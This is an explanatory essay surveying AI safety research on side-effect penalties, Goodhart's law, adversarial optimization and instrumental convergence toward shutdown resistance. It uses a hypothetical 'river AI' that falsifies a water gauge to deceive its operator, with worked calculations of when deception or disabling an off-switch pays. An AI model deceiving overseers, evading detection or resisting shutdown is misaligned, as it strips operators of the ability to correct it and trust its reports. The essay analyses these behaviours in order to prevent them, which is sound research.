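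Their example has two states, $x_0$ and $x_1$. By default the world moves from $x_0$ to $x_1$ and can't go back, but the agent can hold it at $x_0$. The extra reward is for being able to carry out a future task, which needs $x_0$ with probability $F(0)$ and $x_1$ with probability $F(1)$. Holding the world at $x_0$ keeps both tasks possible and only delays the one that needs $x_1$ by a step. With a discount factor of $\gamma$ per step, it beats the default whenever

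$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)\,F(1)$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the agent will interfere unless the future task is at least 100 times as likely to need $x_1$. So an agent that values keeping its options open will usually try to stop anything irreversible.

Their remedy is an imaginary reference agent that has followed the default policy since the start. The real agent earns credit for a future task only once both agents have completed it, so it gets nothing for being able to serve sushi that the diner would have eaten anyway. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to interfere when the environment is deterministic. In their tests, the agent interfered with the sushi once per episode without the reference and never with it.

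The proof does not extend to a world that involves chance. Suppose a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere when the person is going to knock over the vase, and should avoid breaking it in the other 90% of cases. It would have to know which case it was in, and according to the paper, it is unclear how to arrange this outside a simulation.

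### The cost of the other baselines

Measuring change against inaction prevents interference but can cause *offsetting*, where the agent undoes its own work. In another of the 2018 gridworlds, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase deviates from the baseline, and the agent may be penalized for it on every later step. To avoid this penalty, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

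Stepwise inaction fixes this by penalizing each action only once, but it can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step. The usual solution is to simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on, and compare that with what would have happened without its last action.

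Even this method fails when an agent opens the front door to go shopping and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce that penalty. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues favored stepwise inaction, but in 2020 this example led them to recommend comparing with inaction from the start. To prevent offsetting, they suggested rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done.

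Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that this gives the agent a new reason to prevent shutdown, since it keeps collecting reward after it has finished its task. They conclude that offsetting is still unsolved. They also point out that doing nothing isn't always safe, since an AI driving on a highway will probably crash if it stops acting. Krakovna and colleagues had noted that measuring side effects against inaction in such a case would excuse the AI for spilling coffee in the car.

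Turner and colleagues tested versions of AUP on shutdown as well as interference and offsetting. In their shutdown world, the agent is switched off after two steps unless it disables the off-switch. The agents in the table could all predict the results of their actions:

| Version of AUP | Blocks a pallet on its way to a person | Rescues a vase, then puts it back | Disables the off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|
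| Starting state, any change | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inaction, any change | No | Yes | No |
| Stepwise inaction, only losses | No | No | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction, any change | No | No | No |

The off-switch results show why AUP penalizes gains as well as losses. A switched-off agent can't achieve any auxiliary goal, so disabling the switch greatly increases what it can attain. A penalty on losses alone doesn't cover this increase. A penalty on any change does, and in this test the agent under that penalty let the shutdown happen.

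The agent also has to look far enough ahead. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step, so the unscaled penalty is only 1. If the calculation instead follows inaction through to the shutdown, the unscaled penalty is 250. A version of AUP that did not look ahead in this way disabled the switch.

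So a penalty on change can remove one motive for opposing people, but a badly chosen penalty can create another. The off-switch result comes from a tiny world, however, and depends on details. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with starting-state penalties left the switch alone in their tests. Because AUP penalizes gains in ability, it is also linked to research on power-seeking, including Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and theorems that bear on shutdown.

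Each of these methods needs a sensible weight on its penalty. Lindner and colleagues warn that in a chaotic environment almost any action leads to large differences later. A high weight makes the agent do nothing, and a low one may allow serious harm. They add that the size of a change doesn't show whether it is good or bad.

### Larger worlds and language models

The gridworlds were small enough for researchers to list most of what could go wrong. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents in SafeLife to build or remove patterns, and measured side effects by the damage to green cells, which did not affect the reward. They used AUP with a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from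 random exploration.

The results were mixed. In the easiest building task, AUP agents caused 27.8% as many side effects as agents trained with the same algorithm but no penalty. In a task where new cells kept appearing at random, they caused 39% as many and earned 11% more reward. In a building task with more green cells, they caused 63% as many and earned less reward, and in a removal task they caused about three-quarters as many. When Turner and colleagues raised the penalty's weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

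Penalizing any difference from the starting state limited side effects well in the three tasks where the surroundings were otherwise static, and beat AUP in two of them. When new cells kept appearing, the agent usually wandered around and got no reward. A starting-state penalty is reasonable when the agent is the only source of change, which is rarely true of agents that work among people.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP to other ways of scoring actions and adjusts the weight while the agent is running. It provides statistical guarantees on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run, but someone still has to decide which outcomes are undesirable.

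Studies of language-model agents often count a change as a side effect only if the user didn't authorize it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It listed the changes the user had authorized for each task and counted any others the agent made, apart from minor bookkeeping, as *collateral damage*. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer's email might also comment on an internal ticket about the same problem.

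Agents caused collateral damage in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate varied from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Much of the damage came from ambiguous requests, such as forwarding an email when two messages fit the description. The agent should ask which one the user means, but in 38.8% of these cases it acted without asking. Without the ambiguous tasks, the rate among successful runs falls to 4.1%. These figures count breaches of permission rather than actual harm, and human reviewers couldn't agree on some of the cases.

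Instructing agents to confirm before acting reduced collateral damage by 52% to 71% in three models, but it also lowered their task completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points. Training agents to ask may be harder than instructing them to. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that none of its trained agents learned to ask on new tasks where the intended contact was ambiguous.

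A penalty based on permission would avoid the sushi problem. It would count only the agent's own actions, so the agent would gain nothing by stopping a colleague from moving a meeting. But the penalty would not cover the water shortage at the river if the AI had permission to run the pumps at the full rate. It would cover the falsified gauge, which nobody authorized, but would treat it as the same kind of fault as an email sent to the wrong person.

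## What it means for an AI to optimize against people

An AI *optimizes against* people when it searches for actions that succeed by defeating their aims or safeguards. If an operator catches the river AI falsifying her gauge, she can't expect a second gauge to solve the problem, because the AI has just as much reason to falsify that one. By contrast, when an agent emails the wrong person because of an error in its address book, its owner can correct the error and expect the problem to go away. Researchers don't agree on an exact definition of optimizing against people, and several of the concepts they use also apply to systems that oppose nobody.

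### Benign and malign failures

Christiano used the term "malign failure" in 2018 when discussing how reliable an AI has to be. Training usually optimizes for good average performance, but he argued that this isn't enough for a powerful system, because one rare failure could do irreversible damage. He didn't think designers could prevent every failure, so he asked which ones matter most.

In a *benign* failure, the system encounters a situation it can't handle and performs badly. It may behave erratically, or an attacker may exploit it. In a *malign* failure, the system stays competent but pursues an unintended goal. If the river AI had never encountered ice and ran its pumps at random when the intake froze, the failure would be benign, even if a pump burst and killed someone.

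Christiano claims that malign failures, unlike benign ones, systematically disfavor human values. Random pumping leaves the town short of water on some days and well supplied on others, while an AI whose goal requires the river for cooling reduces the town's supply every day. The claim needs some support, since an unintended goal could have nothing to do with what people value. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average because the world already partly reflects what people want, and the same reasoning supports Christiano's claim.

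"Malign" is a wider category than opposition. The river AI fails malignly if it drains the river for its computation, even if it never touches the gauge. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two dangers that would both count as malign, though only the second is likely to involve much opposition. In the first, AI gets better and better at delivering what people can measure but sacrifices what they can't. In the second, training produces influence-seeking behavior.

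Christiano was more hopeful about preventing malign failures than benign ones, because a malign failure requires intelligence and training makes a system intelligent only at things it practices. The part of the system that does the harm must therefore have been active during training, when developers might find it. He expected testing alone to miss many failures. If it takes $2^N$ seconds to find the $N$th failure, a day of testing finds 16 failures, and a year finds only eight more.

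### A goal that is almost right

Christiano acknowledged that the line between benign and malign isn't always clear, and he gave a hard case. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants, then searches every possible strategy for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is even slightly wrong, he wrote, the result is an adversarial optimizer, with a reason to use its intelligence for something at odds with what the person really wants. A small prediction error looks like incompetence, but here it leads the system to work systematically against human values.

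Scott Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) gives an example of how a small error can hardly matter in a weak search but reverse the result of a strong one. If you draw ten random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from 0.499, it will probably be near 0 or 1, with almost equal odds. Changing 0.499 to 0.501 makes hardly any difference. If you draw a million numbers, some will be extremely close to each end, so the number you keep will almost always be near the end that is 0.002 further away. It will be nearly 1 if you measure from 0.499, and nearly 0 if you measure from 0.501.

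Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for a related problem. If an AI searches for high scores on a measure that only approximates what people value, it will tend to find cases where the measure overstates the value. *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten actions. Five are each worth $10, and the AI's estimates of them are typically off by about $2. The other five each lose $20, and its estimates of them are typically off by about $100. The estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. If the errors follow a bell curve, the action with the highest estimate will be a losing one about 90% of the time, compared with 50% if the AI chose at random.

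So a search can do worse than chance even when harm isn't its goal. The article compares the AI to a genie that finds every loophole in a wish, "not because it is an evil genie", but because the highest scores tend to be in loopholes. It also concedes that nobody has convincingly stated when the curse applies. In some simple cases, the option with the highest score is still the best choice, even though its score is inflated.

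The AI in Christiano's hard case is therefore dangerous in much the way an adversary is, but it need not be opposing anyone. It chooses a bad strategy because it has overestimated how much the person would like that strategy. It would be opposing her if she objected and it then looked for a way to stop her from interfering.

### Two arguments for expecting the worst

People who work on AI safety often assume that whatever can go wrong will go wrong. In 2021, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, distinguished several reasons for this assumption, including two that he thought researchers often confused and had recently noticed himself confusing.

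A misaligned AI may optimize against the people overseeing it. Suppose it proposes actions, and ten smart people check them for hidden dangers. If the AI is searching for a harmful action that all ten will miss, it will probably find one, so people aren't safe just because harmful actions are rare.

The other reason is that most of the options you are choosing from are bad. Some researchers argue, for example, that training could produce a deceptive AI because there are more ways to produce a deceptive system than a reliably aligned one. This doesn't mean that training favors deceptive systems. Shlegeris notes that if half of the systems training might produce were aligned, we would have a 50% chance of surviving.

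Some arithmetic makes the difference clearer. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is harmful. If an AI draws $k$ plans at random, the chance that none of them is harmful is

$$0.999^k$$

If each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, the chance that none is harmful is about 99% for ten draws. It falls to 37% for 1,000 draws, so the rarity of harmful draws protects people only while the number of draws is small.

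Suppose one plan in 1,000 is harmful, and the AI picks a harmful plan whenever it finds one. If it searches 5,000 plans, it will find at least one harmful plan 99.3% of the time. Making harmful plans rarer doesn't prevent this if the AI can search enough plans. If they were a thousand times rarer, ten plans drawn at random would all be harmless 99.999% of the time, but a search through five million would still find a harmful one 99.3% of the time.

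A search can choose a harmful plan without aiming at harm. If draining the river finishes the computation sooner than any other plan, a search for the fastest plan will choose it. If harm is unrelated to speed, the fastest plan is still harmful only one time in 1,000. The search favors harmful plans when the features that make them harmful also raise their scores. This happens in opposition, because the plan scores well by defeating people.

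This also affects how developers should estimate the risk of rare disasters. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that even billions of test inputs might not trigger a catastrophe, and proposes estimating its probability from the network's internal structure. Treating internal features as independent can make that estimate too low. If a catastrophe required 20 features to be active at once, and each was active 1% of the time, the estimate would be $10^{-40}$, but an AI that deliberately chose the catastrophe could activate all 20 together. The center argues that deceptive systems would cause catastrophes far more often than harmless ones, because they would sometimes decide to. In experiments, the center's methods had not yet beaten an existing sampling technique.

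Researchers can plan for an adversary without believing that one exists. Shlegeris compares some safety researchers to cryptographers, who assume that someone reads every message because a system that is secure under that assumption will also work in easier conditions.

### Goodhart's law with and without an adversary

Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens, only one of which involves an adversary. The basketball examples below come from Garrabrant's earlier *Goodhart Taxonomy*. The river examples assume the operator uses the gauge to judge whether the town has enough water.

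| Form | Why the measure fails | Basketball | The river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores are partly luck | The tallest candidate is probably not the best player | She allows full pumping on the days with the highest readings, some of which are only waves |
| Extremal | The pattern doesn't hold at extreme values | The tallest person on record needed leg braces to walk | In a flood the reading is very high, but the water is too muddy to drink |
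| Causal | Someone changes the measure without changing what it stood for | A short person takes up basketball to grow taller | She builds a weir that raises the water at the gauge but not at the town |
| Adversarial | An agent with a different goal exploits the measure | Players lie about their height | The AI falsifies the reading |

The forms without an adversary can still do serious damage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a measure that equals the true goal plus an error. When the errors follow a bell curve, the Goodhart effect is weak. But if huge errors are common enough, then among the top-scoring options, higher scores go with worse results.

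But random error doesn't react when people notice it. If the operator averages a week of readings, the waves will mostly cancel out, and they won't grow to compensate. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim argues that people can understand and address regressional and extremal problems beforehand. An adversary is harder to plan for because its behavior depends on which measure people use.

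Manheim and Garrabrant give a simple model of this:

$$M_R = G_R + X \qquad\qquad M_A = G_A \cdot X$$

Here $M_R$ is the measure that people use, $G_R$ is what they want, and $X$ is something irrelevant that also raises the measure. The adversary wants $G_A$, but it selects using the measure $M_A$.

Suppose an employer wants skilled staff ($G_R$) and scores candidates in an interview that also rewards polish ($X$). A recruitment agency wants its friends to get the jobs ($G_A$). Let $G_A$ be 1 for a friend and −1 for a stranger, and let $X$ be 1 for a polished candidate and −1 for an unpolished one. The agency puts forward people for whom $G_A \cdot X$ is 1, namely polished friends and unpolished strangers. Half the shortlist could be strangers, and the friends might be no more skilled than anyone else. But the employer hires the people with the highest scores, most of whom will be the agency's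 friends. If the employer stopped interviewing, the agency would gain nothing by choosing candidates this way.

"Adversarial" in this sense is still broader than opposition, because it requires only an agent with a different goal. Manheim and Garrabrant count the *cobra effect* as adversarial. It is named after a supposed episode in colonial India, in which the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. The breeders only wanted money, so any increase in the number of snakes was a side effect. But if they hid the breeding from officials to keep the payments coming, that was opposition.

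*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* raises the concern that the adversarial form is defined in terms of agents, while the regressional and extremal forms are defined statistically. This is a practical problem for the operator, because statistics may show that her gauge readings no longer match the river without showing why. The adversarial form also needs a capable enough adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied what happens when AI systems optimize an imperfect score. It did not expect to capture the adversarial form because its models were too weak, and it warned that its results might not hold for systems that could manipulate the score.

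### How a system responds to a safeguard

An operator can look for opposition without seeing inside the AI, by adding a safeguard and watching what happens next.

If a safeguard removes a side effect without interfering with the AI's work, the AI loses nothing and has no reason to bring the harm back. Suppose the town builds a tank and fills it from a spring. The shortage shrinks, the pumps run as before, and the AI leaves the tank alone. If a leak makes the tank useless, the shortage stays as it was.

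Opposition differs from indifference because the AI benefits from defeating people. If keeping the operator ignorant saves the AI ten days, and a second gauge then shows her what is happening, the AI has a reason to try any other way of misleading her that takes less than ten days. A practical sign of opposition is therefore that the AI responds to a new safeguard by looking for a way around it. Harm that is only a side effect stays the same or shrinks when people add a safeguard.

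The mark is more useful for detecting opposition than for ruling it out, because an AI that opposes people might still not respond if every other route is too difficult or risky, or if it is waiting for a better moment.

The mark can also wrongly indicate opposition. Suppose the operator protects the town by fitting a limiter to the main pump. The AI still needs cold water, so it turns to a well on the site. The well draws on the groundwater that feeds the river, and the town runs short again. The harm has come back by a new route after people added a safeguard, so the mark indicates opposition. But the AI would have done the same if the main pump had rusted, and it may have no model of the operator at all.

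*Nearest unblocked strategy* names this pattern in an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed many articles on alignment. It describes an AI whose goal is human happiness. The AI plans to give people heroin, and when its programmers penalize that, it switches to cocaine. When they penalize every drug on the official list, it starts looking for one that isn't listed. According to the article, this is likely when an AI chooses actions by their results, nobody can list all the similar actions, and the designers haven't fully specified what they value. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, designers can check every square, so a ban on playing in the center works.

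A real program, Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, behaved this way when playing a naval wargame, according to a comment on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. Several times, when the rules changed to rule out its strategy, it found a similar one that the new rules allowed. Christiano, commenting on the Arbital article, agreed with the basic worry but doubted that sensible designers would build an AI to maximize something and then patch it with penalties, since that approach looks doomed anyway.

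The operator can avoid the false alarm by choosing a safeguard that affects the AI only through what people know or do. A second gauge works because, unlike a limiter, it doesn't reduce the AI's water supply, so an AI that is only looking for ways to stay cool has no reason to respond to it. If the AI interferes with the second gauge, its behavior probably depends on what the operator would do with a true reading. Developers should also avoid retraining the AI during the test, because training might select the new behavior even if the AI hadn't worked it out for itself.

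Even then, the result is evidence rather than proof. A formal test of intention would have to establish whether the AI acted partly to mislead the operator.

### Designing to avoid conflict

Yudkowsky prefers to avoid building an AI that opposes people at all. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* states the rule for artificial general intelligence (AGI): "By design, the human operators and the AGI should never come into conflict." If an AI has an off-switch, its designers should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only then how to guard the switch.

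A companion article, *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing*, applies this to internet access. Designers can *direct* an AI so that it would use the internet well. They can *limit* it so that it wouldn't think or act in that area even if it were connected. Or they can *oppose* it by cutting the connection and hoping it finds no way around that. The principle requires designers to rely on directing and limiting, with opposition as a fallback.

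Part of the rationale is that everything an AI computes follows from something its designers chose to run. If the AI is searching for ways to hurt them, they have already made a mistake, and they are wasting computing power even if the search fails. Arbital compares this to building a toaster with a small refrigerator inside to cool the toast. The other part is that designers who rely on the search finding nothing must have thought of every option the AI might consider. They are in the same position as Shlegeris's ten reviewers, and a single rare oversight could defeat them.

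An AI that avoids conflict can still cause side effects, as can one that is indifferent to shutdown. Arbital has a related test that does cover side effects. An AI fails it if it would cause a disaster after suddenly becoming all-powerful and all-knowing. The river AI fails because it would take whatever water helped it finish, even if that left the town without enough.

Arbital accepts the objection that designers may fail to follow the principle and must plan for that. It compares safeguards to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which engineers build even though they don't plan for the core to melt. Nobody yet knows how to satisfy the principle reliably. The article calls this a major open problem, because a capable enough search for ways to do almost any task will also find ways for the AI to avoid being shut down.

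The reactor comparison also understates the danger in one respect, because a misaligned AI might look for weak points in its containment, while a melting core doesn't. Yudkowsky notes in *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* (2017) that many safeguards matter only after something else has gone wrong, perhaps without anyone noticing. By then the AI may be working against its designers despite their efforts to prevent it, and a safeguard that depends on its cooperation could fail when they need it most. So designers have to choose the AI's goals without relying on safeguards, and build safeguards that would work even if those goals were wrong.

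At the river, this means building an AI that has no reason to mislead the operator and also giving her a second gauge that it can't write to. If the AI ever tries to interfere with that gauge, even if the attempt fails, she should stop relying on the design and find out which of its assumptions was false.

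## Why an AI with an unrelated goal may resist shutdown

People can stop a side effect if they can switch off the AI that causes it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that harm from an AI that doesn't seek power is easier to contain, because such a system won't try to keep the power it has when people intervene. An AI that works to keep itself running is much harder to correct. According to a well-known argument, almost any goal gives an AI some reason to avoid shutdown, because it can do little to achieve the goal once it is off.

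### The argument step by step

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) starts with the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so if it chooses the actions that lead to the most good chess, it has a reason to stay on. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this logic, although people at his early lectures had strongly objected to it.

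Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the idea with more conditions. Taken together, the two versions need five premises:

1. The AI chooses actions by predicting how well they will serve a goal.
2. The goal concerns the future, and the AI could do something for it later if it were still running.
3. The AI can tell that shutdown would make the goal less likely.
4. It can do something to make shutdown less likely, at a cost smaller than the gain.
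5. Nothing else that guides its choices outweighs that gain.

An AI that meets all five conditions will resist shutdown. If it resists by defeating its operator's efforts, as the river AI does when it falsifies the gauge, it is opposing her.

Each premise can fail. A thermostat doesn't meet the first, and an AI that only has to answer one question within the next second hardly meets the second. The third can fail because software is easy to copy. If the operator switched off the river AI and immediately started an identical copy, the computation would finish on time and the AI would have no reason to object. It would have a strong reason to object if the operator left it running but changed its goal to looking after the town. Bostrom therefore thinks that a software agent's goals may matter more to it than its own survival.

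Omohundro defended the first premise with an argument from economics. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive in circles forever, using up fuel without ending up better off by his own standards. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to remove such weaknesses until it behaves as if it maximized *expected utility*, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Bostrom is more cautious, noting that an agent loses little by having some incoherent beliefs if it doesn't expect to meet anyone who will exploit them.

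The fifth premise is the most disputed. Bostrom argues that because certain means would help with many goals, many intelligent agents will probably pursue those means. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the conclusion doesn't follow. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

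Omohundro left open the possibility that designers could remove the tendencies he described. He called them "drives" because they would be present ["unless explicitly counteracted"](#).

Thorstad mainly argues against a stronger claim, that AI systems will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The river case requires only that the AI deceive one operator, which it will do if falsifying one gauge helps it achieve its goal and nothing stops it.

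### What deception is worth at the river

Suppose that finishing the computation at the full rate is worth 100 to the river AI, finishing late at the reduced rate is worth 90, and shutdown is worth 0. If the AI draws at the full rate and the gauge shows the true level, the operator switches it off half the time. If it falsifies the gauge, she finds out with probability $p$ and then always switches the AI off.

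| Option | Expected value to the AI |
|---|---|
| Full rate, true reading | 50 |
| Reduced rate, true reading | 90 |
| Full rate, false reading | $100(1-p)$ |

Falsifying the gauge is the best option only if $100(1-p)$ is more than 90, so the AI deceives the operator only if $p$ is below 0.1.

If nobody is watching the river, drawing at the full rate with a true reading is worth 100 to the AI. The town runs short, but the AI has no reason to falsify the gauge. If an operator is watching but would catch a false reading only 5% of the time, drawing at the full rate with a false reading is worth 95. The town still runs short, and the operator also has false information. If she would catch a false reading 20% of the time, deception is worth only 80, so the AI draws less water and the town has enough to drink.

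The AI gives the town no weight in any of these cases. The strength of oversight determines whether it has a reason to deceive the operator or to behave well, so she can't conclude from years of good behavior that it cares about the town. If budget cuts reduced her chance of catching it from 20% to 5%, it would falsify the gauge as soon as it noticed. Bostrom makes a similar point about an AI that calculates digits of pi. It might cooperate with people while this produced more digits, then turn on them as soon as it expected to produce more by destroying them.

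The better the honest alternative is, the less detection the operator needs. If drawing less water delayed the computation so much that it was worth only 60, she would need to catch more than 40% of false readings. If a cooling tower raised that value to 99, she would need to catch only slightly more than 1%. So she can discourage deception by improving the honest alternative as well as by inspecting more often.

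### Counting the goals that favor staying on

These calculations depend on one AI's goal. To study AI systems whose goals nobody knows yet, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* how many possible goals would make it best to avoid shutdown.

For example, an agent might be able to either shut down permanently or keep running and settle for good in one of three other states. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four final states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, an agent that wants the highest long-run average reward should avoid shutdown. With thousands of other states to settle in, as in the video game Pac-Man, shutdown would almost never have the highest reward.

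Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state $s$ as its average ability to achieve different goals from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function, $\gamma$ is the discount factor per step, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from $s$. $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over many possible reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't change.

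If every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. Turner and colleagues prove that a state with more options in this sense has at least as much power as one with fewer, for most ways of shuffling any set of rewards among the states. They also prove that agents that maximize long-run average reward tend to avoid any single state they could never leave.

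The theorems cover agents that act optimally in a world with finitely many states, all of which they can observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks don't meet these conditions, but they expect the main conclusions to generalize. The theorems also define "most" by weighting every shuffle equally, whereas designers choose rewards deliberately and usually try to choose good ones.

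The theorems don't require an operator, so an agent can avoid shutdown without opposing anyone. Pac-Man, for example, avoids ghosts by turning down another corridor, which need not defeat anyone's plans. Avoiding shutdown becomes opposition only if the agent defeats someone who is trying to switch it off. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will also tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers other agents.

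One of Thorstad's three criticisms of the theorems is that a result about avoiding shutdown doesn't show that an AI would try to disempower humanity. At most, it shows that an AI already trying to do so would be hard to stop. This is a fair objection to using the theorems as an argument for catastrophe, but it doesn't challenge their claim about shutdown.

His second objection does affect that claim. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had 96 states and there were four outside it, the highest reward would fall inside Dreamland in 96% of shuffles, so by the same counting argument most agents would go there. Either this gives designers an easy way to make AI systems harmless, or it fails because a sensible agent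 would see that all the dreams are much alike, in which case counting states was also a poor guide to how the agent would treat shutdown.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that we learn little about how an agent will behave by shuffling its values. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Most shuffles of his values would favor a crime, because there are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but that doesn't mean he was lucky to turn out law-abiding. Similarly, an AI that is reasonably good at learning values might reliably learn to accept shutdown, however many other values it could have had in theory.

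Later theorems answer parts of this. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drop the assumption that agents behave optimally. Their results cover any method of choosing that depends on the expected utility of outcomes, which would include picking at random among plans that are good enough. Krakovna and Kramár, in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), extend the analysis to trained agents. They assume that an agent learns some goal consistent with its training rewards. Those rewards don't determine the value of situations the agent never encountered, so many goals remain possible. Under simplifying assumptions about which of these goals the agent learns, they prove that it is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Thorstad thinks a capable learner would do better than chance at selecting among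 those goals.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow supposes that an agent's desires are chosen at random and asks what it would then be rational for the agent to choose. He finds some bias towards keeping one's desires, leaving less to chance, and having more choices later, but none towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources. According to Thorstad, Gallow also doubts that disempowering people would keep an agent's options open, since it might leave fewer agents to interact with.

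Christian Tarsney concludes in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025) that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals. But he thinks the claim may not predict much, because we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. He thinks it is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

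So the theorems show that an aversion to shutdown doesn't require an unusual goal. They don't establish how often training will produce that aversion, because that depends on the goals AI systems actually learn. Someone who knows an AI's goal, as in the river example, doesn't need to count shuffles.

### Goals with limits

An essay on the website Human Progress argues that talk of an AI's "goals" misleads people into imagining something like an animal's drive to survive. A chess engine, for example, won't stop anyone from unplugging it one move before checkmate. According to the essay, natural selection gave animals goals that persist in every situation, but designers can give an AI a goal that applies only while it is running and that further instructions always override. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a chess program's goal has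 no meaning outside the moves its designers told it to search.

Both are right about chess engines, which don't satisfy the third premise because they have no representation of the plug. The river AI does represent the plug. Its designers gave it control of the pumps and access to the gauge, so some of the actions it searches affect what the operator will do. An AI agent that can run programs and send messages is in a similar position.

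The Human Progress essay also suggests setting the AI's reward to zero if it resists shutdown at all. This rule might only teach the AI not to get caught, as a penalty for detected cheating might. In the river example, the AI already gains nothing from a false reading that the operator discovers, yet it still falsifies the gauge whenever $p$ is below 0.1.

A modest goal doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to resist shutdown. Bostrom imagines an AI that maximizes the chance that it has made exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep recounting them and testing its counting, since each check would make success very slightly more certain. If checking has no downside and the AI has no better use for its time, it has a reason to continue indefinitely, and so to avoid being shut down. A goal with a deadline would stop this, as would one that treated 99% certainty as good enough,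 provided the AI had learned that goal and not a similar one without the limit.

Thorstad doubts that modern systems would pursue a badly stated goal so single-mindedly. Stuart Russell described a superintelligent system that gives every living person tumors because this is the fastest way to test cancer drugs. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give people tumors. It answered that it would not, because its purpose would be to save lives and not to cause unnecessary harm. This shows that the model could recognize what was wrong with the plan, but it is weaker evidence about what a system would do if it controlled a laboratory, because a system can know what people value without being motivated by it.

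Carlsmith gives a more detailed reason for hope in an essay responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He grants that if an AI had slightly wrong long-term goals and pursued them forcefully enough, the result could be worthless to people. But he thinks designers should instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses certain kinds of action, such as resisting shutdown, whatever the long-term results. He compares this to being virtuous or following moral rules, rather than caring only about consequences.

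He lists four things that affect whether an AI goes *rogue*, a term that for him includes resisting shutdown. All four have a place in the river example:

- *satisfaction*, or how much the AI values its best option that isn't rogue, which at the river is worth 90;
- *ambition*, or how much it wants what going rogue could bring, here a computation worth 100;
- *failure aversion*, or how much it wants to avoid the results of a failed attempt, which here means shutdown;
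- *inhibition*, or how averse it is to the rogue action itself.

The original river AI had no inhibition against deception. Suppose it now gives writing a false number a penalty of $c$, which makes deception worth $100(1-p) - c$. With any $c$ above 10, the AI won't falsify the gauge even when it is certain to get away with it, and even if it doesn't care about the town. Carlsmith thinks the main advantage of relying on inhibitions is that $c$ doesn't have to be exactly right.

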